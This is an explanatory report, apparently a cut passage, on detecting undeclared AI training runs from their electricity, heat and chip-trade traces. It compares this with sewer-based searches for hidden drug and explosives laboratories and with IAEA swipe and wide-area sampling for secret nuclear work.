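# Detecting undeclared AI training runs from their physical traces

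## What is an undeclared training run, and what would it mean to find one from outside?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. It occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and those chips draw electricity, give off heat and need cooling. A run is undeclared when its developer is required to report it and has not. Detecting one from outside means inferring it from the site's electricity, water, heat and exhaust, and from the trade in chips and equipment that supplied it.

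Police use physical traces to look for hidden drug laboratories and explosives workshops, as international inspectors do for secret nuclear plants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to catch a state that breaks such an agreement, including satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records. It cites the use of satellite images in nuclear monitoring as a precedent. How far the older methods apply to AI training depends on how much equipment a training run needs and what an observer hopes to establish.

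### Chips, power and cooling

Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output fits the data. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, called FLOPs, and their total measures the size of the run. AI chips perform many of these operations at a time. A site's capacity is commonly given in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s, a 2022 chip, that would match its peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute tracks the world's AI data centres, bases the conversion on the H100's peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, 1.979×10^15 operations per second.

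A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). NVIDIA's datasheet lists up to 700 watts for the H100. But the chip also needs processors, memory and network links around it. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip before any cooling. For a newer generation of NVIDIA systems, Epoch AI puts the peak draw of a whole site at 2.44 times that of its AI chips. The chips account for about 41% of the site's power, other computing equipment for 30%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses for 29%.

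Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat in a very small space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a cabinet of 72 chips, a little over two metres tall, whose processors use more than 100 kW. Cabinets in other data centres commonly use about 10 kW. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove heat that concentrated, so operators pump liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips, transfer the heat to water, and release the heat outdoors. The outdoor equipment is usually either a cooling tower, which evaporates water, or an air-cooled chiller, which blows air across refrigerant coils and loses much less water. An outsider cannot observe the computation itself but may be able to measure the equipment that powers and cools the chips.

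### The size of a run

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the more conservative basis for a calculation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they deliver 40% of that peak. Over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.5×10^21 operations:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000 chips

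At 1.4 kW per chip with cooling, the run needs about 40 MW, roughly the demand of a small city. Epoch AI compares a site of just under 50 MW with Albany, New York. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips would cost about $1 billion.

The 40 MW estimate depends on several assumptions, some of which the developer controls. It allows 1.4 kW per chip, which implies an efficient site where cooling and losses add only a tenth to the servers' draw. If they add 40%, as Epoch AI assumes at peak for operators other than the biggest cloud companies, the same run needs about 52 MW. A developer could reduce the requirement to 13.5 MW by spreading the work over 300 days on 9,600 chips. Most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, and an H100 processes those twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If utilisation held at 40%, switching to 8-bit would cut the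 100-day run to 14,500 chips and 20 MW, and the 300-day run to fewer than 5,000 chips and about 7 MW.

Newer chips lower the power again. In Epoch AI's snapshot of 27 November 2026, Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, had 946 MW of power for computing equipment and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent before cooling, against 1.275 kW for actual H100s. At that rate, the example run would need between 30 and 35 MW with cooling. The gain depends on access to the best chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips and needs 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW each. The same run there would draw about 61 MW before cooling. A country cut off from leading chips by export controls would therefore have two and a half times as much electricity and heat to hide.

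The example is small compared with the largest sites of late 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the leading system of March 2025 at about 300 MW. By November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached 1,037 MW, and a fuller listing by Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures are site capacities, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that one training run does not necessarily use a whole site. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the leading site at the time could have completed more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. On the example's assumptions, Colossus 2 at its November size could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

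The largest training run with a public estimate is for Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would be well above 10^27 FLOP, though developers seldom publish how much compute they use.

### What developers have to declare

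Two laws in force impose duties based on the size of a training run. One is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission is reviewing that threshold. Under the Commission's text of *Article 52* as of July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. If the Commission learns of such a model without being notified, it may itself designate the model as posing systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Evidence from outside could in principle prompt such a designation. However, IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research or development before that point. This leaves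 a large gap, because a developer who trains a very large model and keeps it in-house may have nothing to declare.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the obligations fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. They must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. These duties require companies to disclose how they manage their models, but they don't create a register of when and where training runs happen. The European notification has to demonstrate that a model meets the EU threshold, but it doesn't create such a register either.

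A register of that kind, or an outright ban, appears only in proposals for treaties, some of which would also send inspectors to suspected sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, of which four name thresholds. Scher and colleagues (2025) would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit them above 10^24. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) would prohibit runs above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025) would require a licence from 10^25 and draw the absolute limit at 10^27. The assumptions of the sizing example turn these numbers into equipment:

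| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | H100s for 100 days | Power with cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins (Scher) | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10^24 | Prohibition (Scher) | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | EU notification; prohibition (Al Ramiah); licence (Miotti, Aguirre) | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10^27 | Prohibition (Miotti, Aguirre) | 290,000 | 400 MW |

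The largest undeclared runs need a power supply fit for a large industrial plant, while the smallest need only three chips in an office. A judgement about whether outsiders can find undeclared runs therefore makes sense only if we say which row it refers to.

Some of the proposals also limit computing capacity, whatever it is used for. Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, and Miotti and colleagues would prohibit those above 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at their 16-bit rate. This matters for detection because the building that houses a cluster is easier to observe than the computation running inside it.

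### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

To find a training run can mean at least four things, and success at one of them does not bring success at the next.

The easiest thing to detect is that computing capacity exists. Chip sales can show this without revealing where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that its database of AI data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. About half of the capacity implied by manufacturers' sales is therefore missing from the best public map. Little of it is necessarily secret, because the database leaves out most older sites, and sites below 100 MW are harder to find.

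Locating the capacity means tying it to a particular building. If the rule limits capacity, this is almost enough to show a breach, since an unregistered site above the permitted size is itself a violation. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly distinguish finding hidden facilities from checking activity inside known ones.

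Finding a site is easier than telling whether it is training a model. The chips used for training are also used to run experiments and answer users' questions, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Even when Epoch AI can observe a site fully, it often cannot tell who rents it. A developer could also carry out an undeclared run inside a well-known, lawful data centre, where observers already expect heat and power demand.

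Proving a breach also requires establishing who ran the computation, how many operations it took, whether the rule applied and whether a declaration is missing. Suppose an observer knows that a site with 29,000 H100s drew 40 MW for 100 days and did nothing but train. The site could have completed one run of 10^26 FLOP or five separate runs of 2×10^25 FLOP, each above the European threshold but below the Californian one, and the power reading would be the same.

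All four are time-sensitive. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. An observer who needs six months to identify a site will miss all of a 100-day run and may have to rely on whatever evidence it left behind.

### What makes a trace useful

A signature is a measurable trace that an activity leaves outside the building where it happens. Four tests determine whether a signature can support any of these tasks.

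Heat has to leave the site because the chips would otherwise fail within minutes, although an operator has some choice over where it emerges. The model itself is a file of numbers and can stay on the site indefinitely.

Specificity is how rarely anything other than a training run produces a given trace. Hospitals and offices also have large chillers, and cryptocurrency mines normally draw a steady electrical load.

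A useful trace stands out from the background, meaning the same kind of trace from ordinary, permitted sources nearby. This is different from specificity, and a trace can have one without the other. The exhaust of a gas turbine is conspicuous in an empty desert but doesn't show what the electricity is for. A hum that only AI servers make would be specific, but it would be useless beside a motorway because traffic noise would drown it out.

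Physical traces differ in how long they last after a training run ends. Cooling towers remain standing, but the warm air above them is gone within hours, so anyone who arrives later must rely on someone having recorded it.

A trace that scores poorly on specificity or background produces false alarms, which are positive readings at sites where the activity is absent. How much harm they do depends on the base rate, the share of searched sites where the activity is present. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Suppose investigators search 1,000 such sites, two of which conceal an undeclared run, using a measurement that detects 90% of concealed runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It will flag about 50 sites without a run and probably both sites with one, so about one alarm in 29 will be correct. Cutting the false-alarm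 rate to one in a thousand would make nearly two alarms in three correct. Alternatively, investigators could add a second, equally accurate measurement with independent errors and act only when both were positive. About two in five of these joint alarms would be correct, but investigators would miss about a fifth of the real cases instead of a tenth.

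## How are hidden drug laboratories and explosives workshops found from their waste?

A hidden drug laboratory or explosives workshop turns purchased chemicals, called precursors, into a product, and some of what goes in comes out as waste. Police can look for the purchases in sales records, or for the waste in drains, air and rubbish. Electricity use often exposes cannabis farms, but it is little help in finding a workshop that fits into an ordinary kitchen.

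### From the drain to the building

The European research project EMPHASIS studied how traces leave an explosives workshop. Its findings are in the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. People who work with volatile chemicals need ventilation, so vapour escapes through kitchen fans, windows and chimneys. When they wash their equipment, leftover precursors, by-products and dissolved salts go down the drain. Powders that do not evaporate leave particles on door handles and banisters, much as work with nuclear material leaves dust that inspectors can collect. Outside, wind dilutes the vapour, and wastewater from other households dilutes the rinsings.

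Chemicals are easier to trace through sewers than through air because sewage flows in one direction through a branching network. If a sensor detects the chemical in only one of two pipes that meet at a junction, the source must be upstream on that pipe, and searchers can repeat the test at the next junction. If every junction joined two equal branches, ten successive tests would narrow about 1,000 branches to one. But searchers with only a few sensors have to move them between tests, and they can continue only if the laboratory discharges more waste each time.

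Narrowing the search from a street to a single building is difficult. *An Internet-of-Things Enabled Smart System for Wastewater Monitoring* (Solano, Krause and Wöllgens, 2022) explains that private drains are too narrow for a sensing device, and that entering one requires the owner's permission or a warrant, which could alert the people inside. The system it describes, built for the microMole project, therefore stays in the public sewer. One detector sits just upstream of the point where a building's drain joins the sewer, and another just downstream. Each measures acidity and electrical conductivity about once a second. If the downstream detector registers a sudden change that the upstream one did not, the waste probably came from the building between them. A sampler further along the pipe then stores some of the wastewater for laboratory analysis. Neighbouring buildings can share detectors,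 so a row of N buildings needs N + 1 detectors.

Ordinary wastewater changes through the day as people wash, cook and sleep, so each detector predicts its next reading from the recent trend and raises an alarm only when the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a set amount.

### How dilution hides a discharge

Suppose someone rinses away 1 kg of a salt with a molar mass of 100 grams, which is 10 moles. EMPHASIS used ion-selective electrodes, whose voltage depends on the concentration of a particular dissolved ion. CORDIS puts their usual detection limit at about a millimole per litre or lower, and notes that sewage is too dirty for the far lower limits possible in a laboratory. Taking 1 millimole per litre as the limit, the average concentration passing a sensor is:

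concentration = amount of salt ÷ (sewer flow × duration of the pulse)

In a street sewer carrying 1 litre per second, a ten-minute discharge of 10 moles gives a concentration of 10 ÷ (1 × 600) moles per litre, or about 17 millimoles per litre, which is about 17 times the detection limit. By the time the waste reaches a main sewer carrying 100 litres per second, the pulse may last half an hour. The concentration would then be 10 ÷ (100 × 1,800) moles per litre, or about 0.056 millimoles per litre, which is about one-eighteenth of the detection limit.

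The pulse stretches because water moves faster in the middle of the pipe than along its walls. Solano and colleagues express the effect on the height of the peak as:

h = h₀ × σ₀ ÷ √(σ₀² + 2Dt/v²)

Here h₀ and σ₀ are the pulse's original height and width in time, D measures how strongly the sewer spreads dissolved material, t is the travel time and v is the speed of the water. The same amount of chemical passes each point, but over a longer period and at a lower peak. Water joining from side pipes lowers the peak further.

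Larger discharges stay detectable for longer. *Cost-Efficient Coverage of Wastewater Networks by IoT Monitoring Devices* (Sikorski, Solano Donado and Kozdrowski, 2022) simulates the release of 50 litres of strong acid with a conductivity of 1,400 millisiemens per centimetre, against about 1.3 for normal wastewater. If conductivity simply averages as the liquids mix, the discharge will stay above an alarm level of 2 until it has mixed with about 100 cubic metres of wastewater, and above an alarm level of 4 until it has mixed with about 26. Sikorski and colleagues warn that industrial discharges can become undetectable several hundred metres downstream in a populated area, so a city needs sensors at many points.

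Laboratory instruments are far more sensitive. Emke, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Enantiomer profiling of high loads of amphetamine and MDMA in communal sewage*, could measure MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy, down to 12 nanograms per litre of sewage. Their sampler in the Dutch city of Utrecht took a portion for every 400 cubic metres of sewage, on average every 6.8 minutes, which implies a flow of about 85,000 cubic metres a day. At that flow, one gram of MDMA spread over the day would be just enough to measure. But the previous year's samples had shown 9.3 grams a day, apparently from people who had taken the drug. An analyst at the treatment plant can therefore detect tiny amounts from anywhere in the city, but cannot tell from the amount alone whether a laboratory produced them or which street they came from.

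### Three European projects

The Swedish Defence Research Agency led the EMPHASIS project from 2011 to 2014. Physics Today's *Sewer sensors could help identify drug and explosives labs* (2013) puts its budget at €4.5 million and says it grew out of the London transport bombings of 7 July 2005. Fumes had killed plants around the house where the bombers prepared their explosives. According to CORDIS, the project planned to cover a wide area with fixed sensors, add more in the area of any alert, and then send mobile units to pinpoint the building.

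The system combined the sewer electrodes with laser beams that detected vapour along paths of up to 400 metres, and with laser cameras that identified particles on surfaces. The best-documented air sensor had detection limits ranging from 300 to below 100 parts per billion-metres, which is the concentration multiplied by the length of beam inside the plume. In a plume 10 metres across, the sensor could therefore detect an average concentration of roughly 10 to 30 parts per billion.

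The main demonstration took place in September 2014 at the agency's Grindsjön test site, south of Stockholm. Researchers released target chemicals under controlled conditions. The air sensors detected four compounds, including vapour vented from a cabin with a kitchen inside. The sewer unit identified its targets in rain and strong wind without reacting to harmless substances, and the laser cameras found precursor particles on a parked car 10 to 15 metres away. The detailed results are classified. CORDIS describes the approach as viable "for certain scenarios" and suggests it might have uncovered the Leeds bomb factory. The demonstration does little to support this, because the researchers knew where to place their sensors and did not have to search a city.

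Combining sensors only partly solves this problem. CORDIS argues that false alarms should become much rarer when the two laser cameras must agree, because they use different parts of the spectrum and so make independent errors. This helps with false alarms caused by measurement errors, but fertiliser was one of the test substances, and both cameras could still raise a false alarm by correctly identifying traces of it on a gardener's car.

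The microMole project looked for laboratories making amphetamine-type drugs. It ran from September 2015 to February 2019 with a budget of €4.99 million, according to *Sewage Monitoring System For Tracking Synthetic Drug Laboratories*, a summary by the project's Polish partner, the Central Forensic Laboratory of the Police. Its detectors sit on rings that a crawling robot installs against the wall of a sewer pipe. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* states that the sampler started on average 350 milliseconds after the detectors identified an abrupt change. The sampler could collect three 1.5-millilitre samples.

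The project also built a chemical sensor using polymers designed to recognise particular molecules, but could not integrate it into the finished prototype. Sewage conditions varied too much, and the team did not find a reliable way to tell from the sensor's output whether a target substance was present. In CORDIS's *Urban drug labs may soon have no place to hide*, the coordinator lists identifying a chemical in sewage among the challenges the team overcame. According to the technical report, however, the prototype measured only acidity and conductivity, and the police would have to send its samples to a laboratory to learn what had caused an alarm.

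Solano and colleagues tested the detection method in a simulated network of 42 buildings, with 50- and 100-litre discharges of industrial chemicals. When every manhole had a device, each discharge was detected by at least one of them. A single device did much worse for some substances. Across all combinations of building and downstream manhole, the conductivity sensor detected 97% of acid discharges and 82% of salt discharges. The acidity sensor detected 17% of 100-litre alkali discharges at night and 3% during the morning peak in water use.

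In December 2018, German and Polish police supervised 14 releases, most of them of two litres, into a 22-metre test sewer in Berlin. Dishwasher waste, table salt and citric acid did not trigger the alarm. Simulated industrial waste did, and whenever it entered between the detectors, the sampler collected some of it. Pipe cleaner also triggered the alarm, because it changed the readings in much the same way as one of the industrial wastes. Adjusting the thresholds might exclude it, but the result shows that acidity and conductivity do not reliably distinguish household products from the waste the police want to find.

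SYSTEM took over parts of microMole and widened the search to household rubbish and air. It ran from September 2018 to February 2022 and cost €9.09 million, of which the EU paid €7.93 million, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. CORDIS's *Smart solution for hazardous substances detection* lists the planned sensors, including metal-oxide gas sensors, recognition polymers, acidity and conductivity probes, and automated instruments that separate a sample into its chemical components. A monitoring centre would combine the readings and estimate where the source was.

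The partners tested the network in Bratislava, Idstein, Latina, Munich, Rome and Warsaw, according to the Central Forensic Laboratory of the Police. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* claims more effective detection and localisation of clandestine sites, but names no laboratory that the network found and gives no false-alarm rate. The published results of EMPHASIS and microMole likewise concern staged releases. The three projects together cost more than €18 million, and there is no reported case of their sensors leading police to a real laboratory.

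One such case comes from Zhongshan, China, where police used wastewater analysis to help track down and arrest a drug manufacturer, according to the environmental chemist Li Xiqing in Scientific American's *China Expands Surveillance of Sewage to Police Illegal Drug Use* (July 2018). Li was working with the police and doesn't say how much the analysis contributed. The case makes it plausible that the method can help, but doesn't show how often it would succeed.

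### Telling dumped waste from drug use

Routine wastewater monitoring is now common. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Wastewater analysis and drugs* covers around 115 European cities and towns, but it is meant to estimate how much people consume. To find drug production, analysts have to separate dumped drugs and production waste from what users excrete.

Emke and colleagues distinguished unused MDMA from MDMA that had passed through people by measuring the proportions of its two mirror-image forms. Illicit production normally yields equal amounts of both, but the human body breaks down one form faster, so users excrete an uneven mixture. A share of 0.5 for the more slowly broken-down form indicates unused MDMA, and a higher share indicates that the drug has passed through people.

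In Utrecht in 2010 the share was 0.68, as expected if people had taken the drug. In 2011 the average amount of MDMA reaching the treatment plant rose to 184 grams a day, about 20 times the 2010 figure. If users had excreted all of it, 5.5% of the city's residents aged 15 to 64 would have had to take a dose every day. The share was 0.51 on the first two days of sampling, then climbed slowly to 0.57 as the amount of MDMA fell. If used MDMA has a share of 0.68, a mixture at 0.51 is about 94% unused. This is consistent with the amounts, since consumption at the 2010 level would account for only 5% of the 2011 average.

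A police raid two days before sampling began probably caused the abnormal MDMA readings. Officers had found tablet-making equipment in a private home, and empty bags that could have held 30 kg of MDMA. Emke and colleagues learned of the raid from online police reports after noticing the readings. Their chemical analysis explained where the MDMA probably came from, but the police had already found the site.

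The same test failed for amphetamine in Eindhoven. The average amount rose from 99 grams a day in 2010 to 1,431 in 2011, but the amounts of the drug's two mirror-image forms were almost equal in both years. Either dumping or people using different forms of the drug could explain this.

By-products can provide clearer evidence. *Wastewater-based epidemiology generated forensic information* (2018) investigated a small Dutch sewage plant that had stopped working properly and was receiving unusually large amounts of amphetamine. The study used a broad chemical screen to look for intermediates, impurities and by-products of manufacture as well as known drugs. These showed that someone had dumped production waste and indicated which production route the makers had used. Reymond, Emke and colleagues later selected 28 presumed markers of MDMA and amphetamine production in *Retrospective suspect and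 non-target screening combined with similarity measures*. In the United States, Ciesielski, Veitenheimer and colleagues sampled closer to the source in *Detection of One Pot Methamphetamine Laboratories via Wastewater Sampling*. They tested 105 samples from manholes, pumping stations and treatment plants in three states for a by-product of small methamphetamine laboratories.

The heat from an AI chip carries no such marker to separate training from other uses.

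Even a perfect marker locates only the waste, which may be far from the laboratory. CORDIS's account of microMole assumes that producers typically pour most of their waste into public sewers, but Emke and colleagues describe open dumping as the most common method for MDMA waste in the Netherlands, with 60 recorded incidents in 2011 and 90 in 2012. Some producers release waste from moving manure tankers. Tracing such waste upstream would lead investigators to a roadside or a manhole, and they would still have to find out who had driven there.

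### Purchases, tips and accidents

Sales records can point to a site before it produces any waste. Article 12 of the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking requires countries to monitor international trade in listed precursors. Manufacturers, traders and retailers must tell the authorities about suspicious orders. For the most tightly controlled substances, an importing country can also ask to receive the exporter's and importer's names, the quantity and the expected dispatch date before a shipment leaves.

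The EU has a similar system for explosives. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying certain precursors above set concentrations without a licence. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Grounds for suspicion include an unusual quantity or a buyer who cannot plausibly explain the intended use. Businesses must also report significant thefts and losses.

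A purchase report may include a buyer's name or delivery address, which a sewer reading never does. The weakness of purchase reports is that the same chemicals have many lawful uses and buyers can split their orders. According to CORDIS, one group preparing attacks on London in 2005 allegedly bought 443 litres of a common chemical in one- and four-litre containers over about ten weeks. That is at least 111 containers, any one of which would have looked like an ordinary purchase, so someone had to add them up to see the pattern.

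Producers can also switch to chemicals not yet on the list. Emke and colleagues report that a shortage of one MDMA precursor pushed producers towards alternatives that required an extra production step and created more waste. Purchase controls can thus make the physical trace larger. Another EU project, EXPEDIA, tried to make precursors harder to misuse by mixing additives into them. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the project accepts that people will always find ways around both regulations and additives. A later project, described in CORDIS's *Understanding, tracking and preventing the use of home-made explosives*, used both software to monitor supply chains and drones to detect chemical traces.

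The three sensor projects published no count comparing sites found by sensors with sites found through sales reports, neighbours or accidents. The individual cases favour the older methods. Police were dismantling amphetamine laboratories long before sewer sensors existed, and 80% of those dismantled worldwide in 2008 were in Europe, according to CORDIS. In Utrecht the raid came before the chemical evidence, and at the small Dutch treatment plant the investigation began after a breakdown. Neighbours are not reliable either. In Leeds a resident later described a smell strong enough to kill plants, but investigators identified the house only after the attack.

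microMole was meant for use where police already suspected drug production in an area, or had strong suspicions about a small part of one. This makes sense because the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, only one alarm in 29 was correct. If a tip narrows the search to 20 sites, one of them guilty, about half of the same detector's alarms will be correct.

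## What has trace sampling achieved against secret nuclear and chemical weapons work?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear work to weapons, usually start at a building that a government has declared or that someone already suspects. They wipe dust from surfaces there and send it to a laboratory. This swipe sampling has exposed work that governments denied. The agency has also studied wide-area environmental sampling, collecting air, water or soil across a region to find nuclear facilities whose location is unknown. Someone looking for an undeclared AI training run could likewise have to check a site that has already been identified or search a region for an unknown one.

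### Swipe sampling

The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes a kit of two pairs of latex gloves, 6 to 10 cotton cloths, and bags to seal them in. Inspectors open it only at the place of inspection. Stray dust can ruin the result, so they generally work in pairs, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. One inspector wipes, the other holds the bag, and they do not swap roles that day.

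Trace sampling works because no plant is perfectly sealed. Moving solid material creates particles, some of which pass through even the finest ventilation filters. Staff, equipment and air currents carry them into adjacent rooms, and even thorough washing is unlikely to remove them all. The IAEA tested the method in the mid-1990s at nuclear sites in 11 countries. At a South African enrichment site, swipes from auxiliary rooms and from outside the buildings gave results comparable to those from the process area. In Australia, a building still held traces of a small enrichment programme that had closed 14 years earlier.

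The IAEA's instruments can identify uranium and plutonium in amounts below one trillionth of a gram. A ball of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, so one invisible speck can be enough. A laboratory can find that speck among thousands of others by fixing the dust to clear plastic and exposing it to neutrons in a reactor. The neutrons split uranium and plutonium atoms, which leaves tracks in the plastic marking the particles to pick out. A mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, then measures each of these particles.

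Analysing single particles costs much more than analysing the whole swipe, but it can reveal weapons material that an average would hide. Suppose a swipe holds 1,000 equal specks of natural uranium and one speck of the same size that is 90% uranium-235. The whole swipe would average about 0.8% uranium-235, which looks like barely enriched uranium, but the one speck measured separately would still show 90%.

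Uranium atoms come in several weights, called isotopes. Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium almost everywhere on Earth, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the uranium-235 share to between 3% and 5% for common power reactors and far above 20% for an effective weapon, and leaves behind depleted uranium with less than 0.7%. A particle with an altered ratio therefore shows that someone has processed uranium in a nuclear programme. Finding the rarer isotope uranium-236 in an enrichment plant shows that the plant has handled uranium recovered from reactor fuel, and the amount of uranium-234 can indicate which enrichment technique the operators used.

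This makes the trace far more specific than the acidity and conductivity readings from the Berlin sewer, but an isotope ratio doesn't show where or when the uranium was processed. At the Australian site, inspectors found uranium more depleted than the operators had declared. The innocent explanation was that the operators had fed the centrifuge already depleted uranium in early tests. At another site, inspectors found a particle enriched to 30% that matched no work done there and may have arrived with an earlier visitor. In Iraq, a scientist from a US national laboratory apparently shed specks from his own workplace at several sites, and inspectors later collected them as evidence.

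### Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked that declared nuclear material was still where it should be. Its inspectors missed prototype weapons facilities that Iraq had built at the same locations as the civilian ones under inspection. The agreement that ended the Gulf War gave the United Nations the right to inspect every declared or suspected nuclear site. Before the inspectors arrived, Iraq removed much of the most incriminating equipment and prepared stories to explain the rest.

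The inspectors could not use conventional sampling at one bombed facility, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. The towels picked up the whole range of uranium, from depleted to highly enriched. The first eight inspections of 1991 produced 464 samples of non-nuclear materials, including smears, soil and vegetation, and early results helped inspectors decide where to sample next. The greatest surprise was uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, experts took a while to accept that Iraq had revived the electromagnetic method, an energy-intensive technique that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then quickly replaced. After three inspections, the samples and other evidence forced Iraqi officials to admit the programme.

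Inspectors took these samples inside buildings they already suspected, so sampling established what Iraq had done there and disproved its cover stories, but did not lead anyone to the sites. IAEA staff later said that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have revealed the work. The Office of Technology Assessment adds that Iraq might have moved the work away from inspected sites if it had known about the sampling. That would have made the programme more expensive, and perhaps easier to notice by other means, but swipe samples from the inspected sites would not have detected it.

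In North Korea, too, the inspectors began with facilities that the government had declared. Their samples, together with other information, led the IAEA to conclude that the reprocessing there did not match the plutonium in the country's initial report. The sampling helped reveal undeclared activity, but at a site the inspectors already knew about.

In Iran, an opposition group had publicly named the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, before the IAEA took any samples. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied having used nuclear material. It kept inspectors from sampling for months and altered the building considerably. The IAEA still found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium in swipes taken in August 2003, and in October Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. The samples had confirmed an existing suspicion,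 but they could not by themselves show where the highly enriched uranium had been made. Iran said those particles had come in on second-hand parts from abroad. In 2005, after comparing them with swipes from Pakistani components, the IAEA reported that its results tended to support Iran's account for most of the contamination.

In September 2007 Israel bombed and destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria, and the United States later gave the IAEA intelligence that it had been a reactor. Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the time inspectors visited in June 2008, but they still found uranium particles. The uranium had natural isotope ratios, but its chemical form showed that it had been processed. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded from the samples, images and other information that the building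 was very likely a reactor. Schoeppner's *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (2018) points out that nobody had identified the plant that would have separated the reactor's plutonium. Inspectors therefore had no suspected plant where they could take swipe samples.

Sampling did not lead inspectors to an unknown building in any of these four countries. *The Case for the Application of Worldwide Marine Radioactivity Studies* cites Iran and Syria as evidence that undeclared facilities are hard to find. It calls wide-area sampling the most effective deterrent but too expensive to use.

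### Searching a region

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's Board of Governors adopted in 1997, widened inspectors' access in the countries that accept it. It lets the agency take samples at a particular location even if the government has not declared it. Article 9 also allows sampling over a wide area, but only after the board has approved the procedures. *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, describes such areas as covering hundreds of thousands of square kilometres.

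In 1999 the IAEA and several member states completed a feasibility study, known as STR-321. The participants assumed a hidden plant making either 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, generally with no known nuclear facilities nearby to confuse the measurements. They found that a sampling network could be expensive even under the best conditions. An air sample had the best chance of detecting the plant. Concentrations in soil were usually too low, and results from water depended heavily on local geography and how the plant handled its waste.

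The participants wanted field trials to check their assumptions, especially about how much the background varied. Kuhn and colleagues report a first air-sampling trial near reprocessing operations, whose results were still incomplete in 2001, and plans for another near an enrichment plant. *Screening of potential sites for undeclared nuclear facilities* (Swindle, Pearson and colleagues, 2001) proposed ruling out unlikely places first, because covering large areas might otherwise require many sampling sites and "exorbitant costs".

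Wide-area sampling was still not routine in July 2024. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability* (2024), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, describes Article 9 as a provision for the future that needs the board's approval, and says that most past assessments found the method very costly. It suggests putting the collection equipment and laboratory in a tractor-trailer.

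The closest example to an operating system was in Iraq, where the inspectors had far wider powers. The IAEA collected water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 river stations every two years. Rivers have the same advantage as sewers, since the source of a trace must lie upstream. The agency did not maintain air-monitoring stations there because they were too expensive. River sampling may miss a small plant, which can keep most of its liquid waste indoors, and a dry region may have too little rain to wash particles into a river.

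### Why plutonium is easier to smell than enriched uranium

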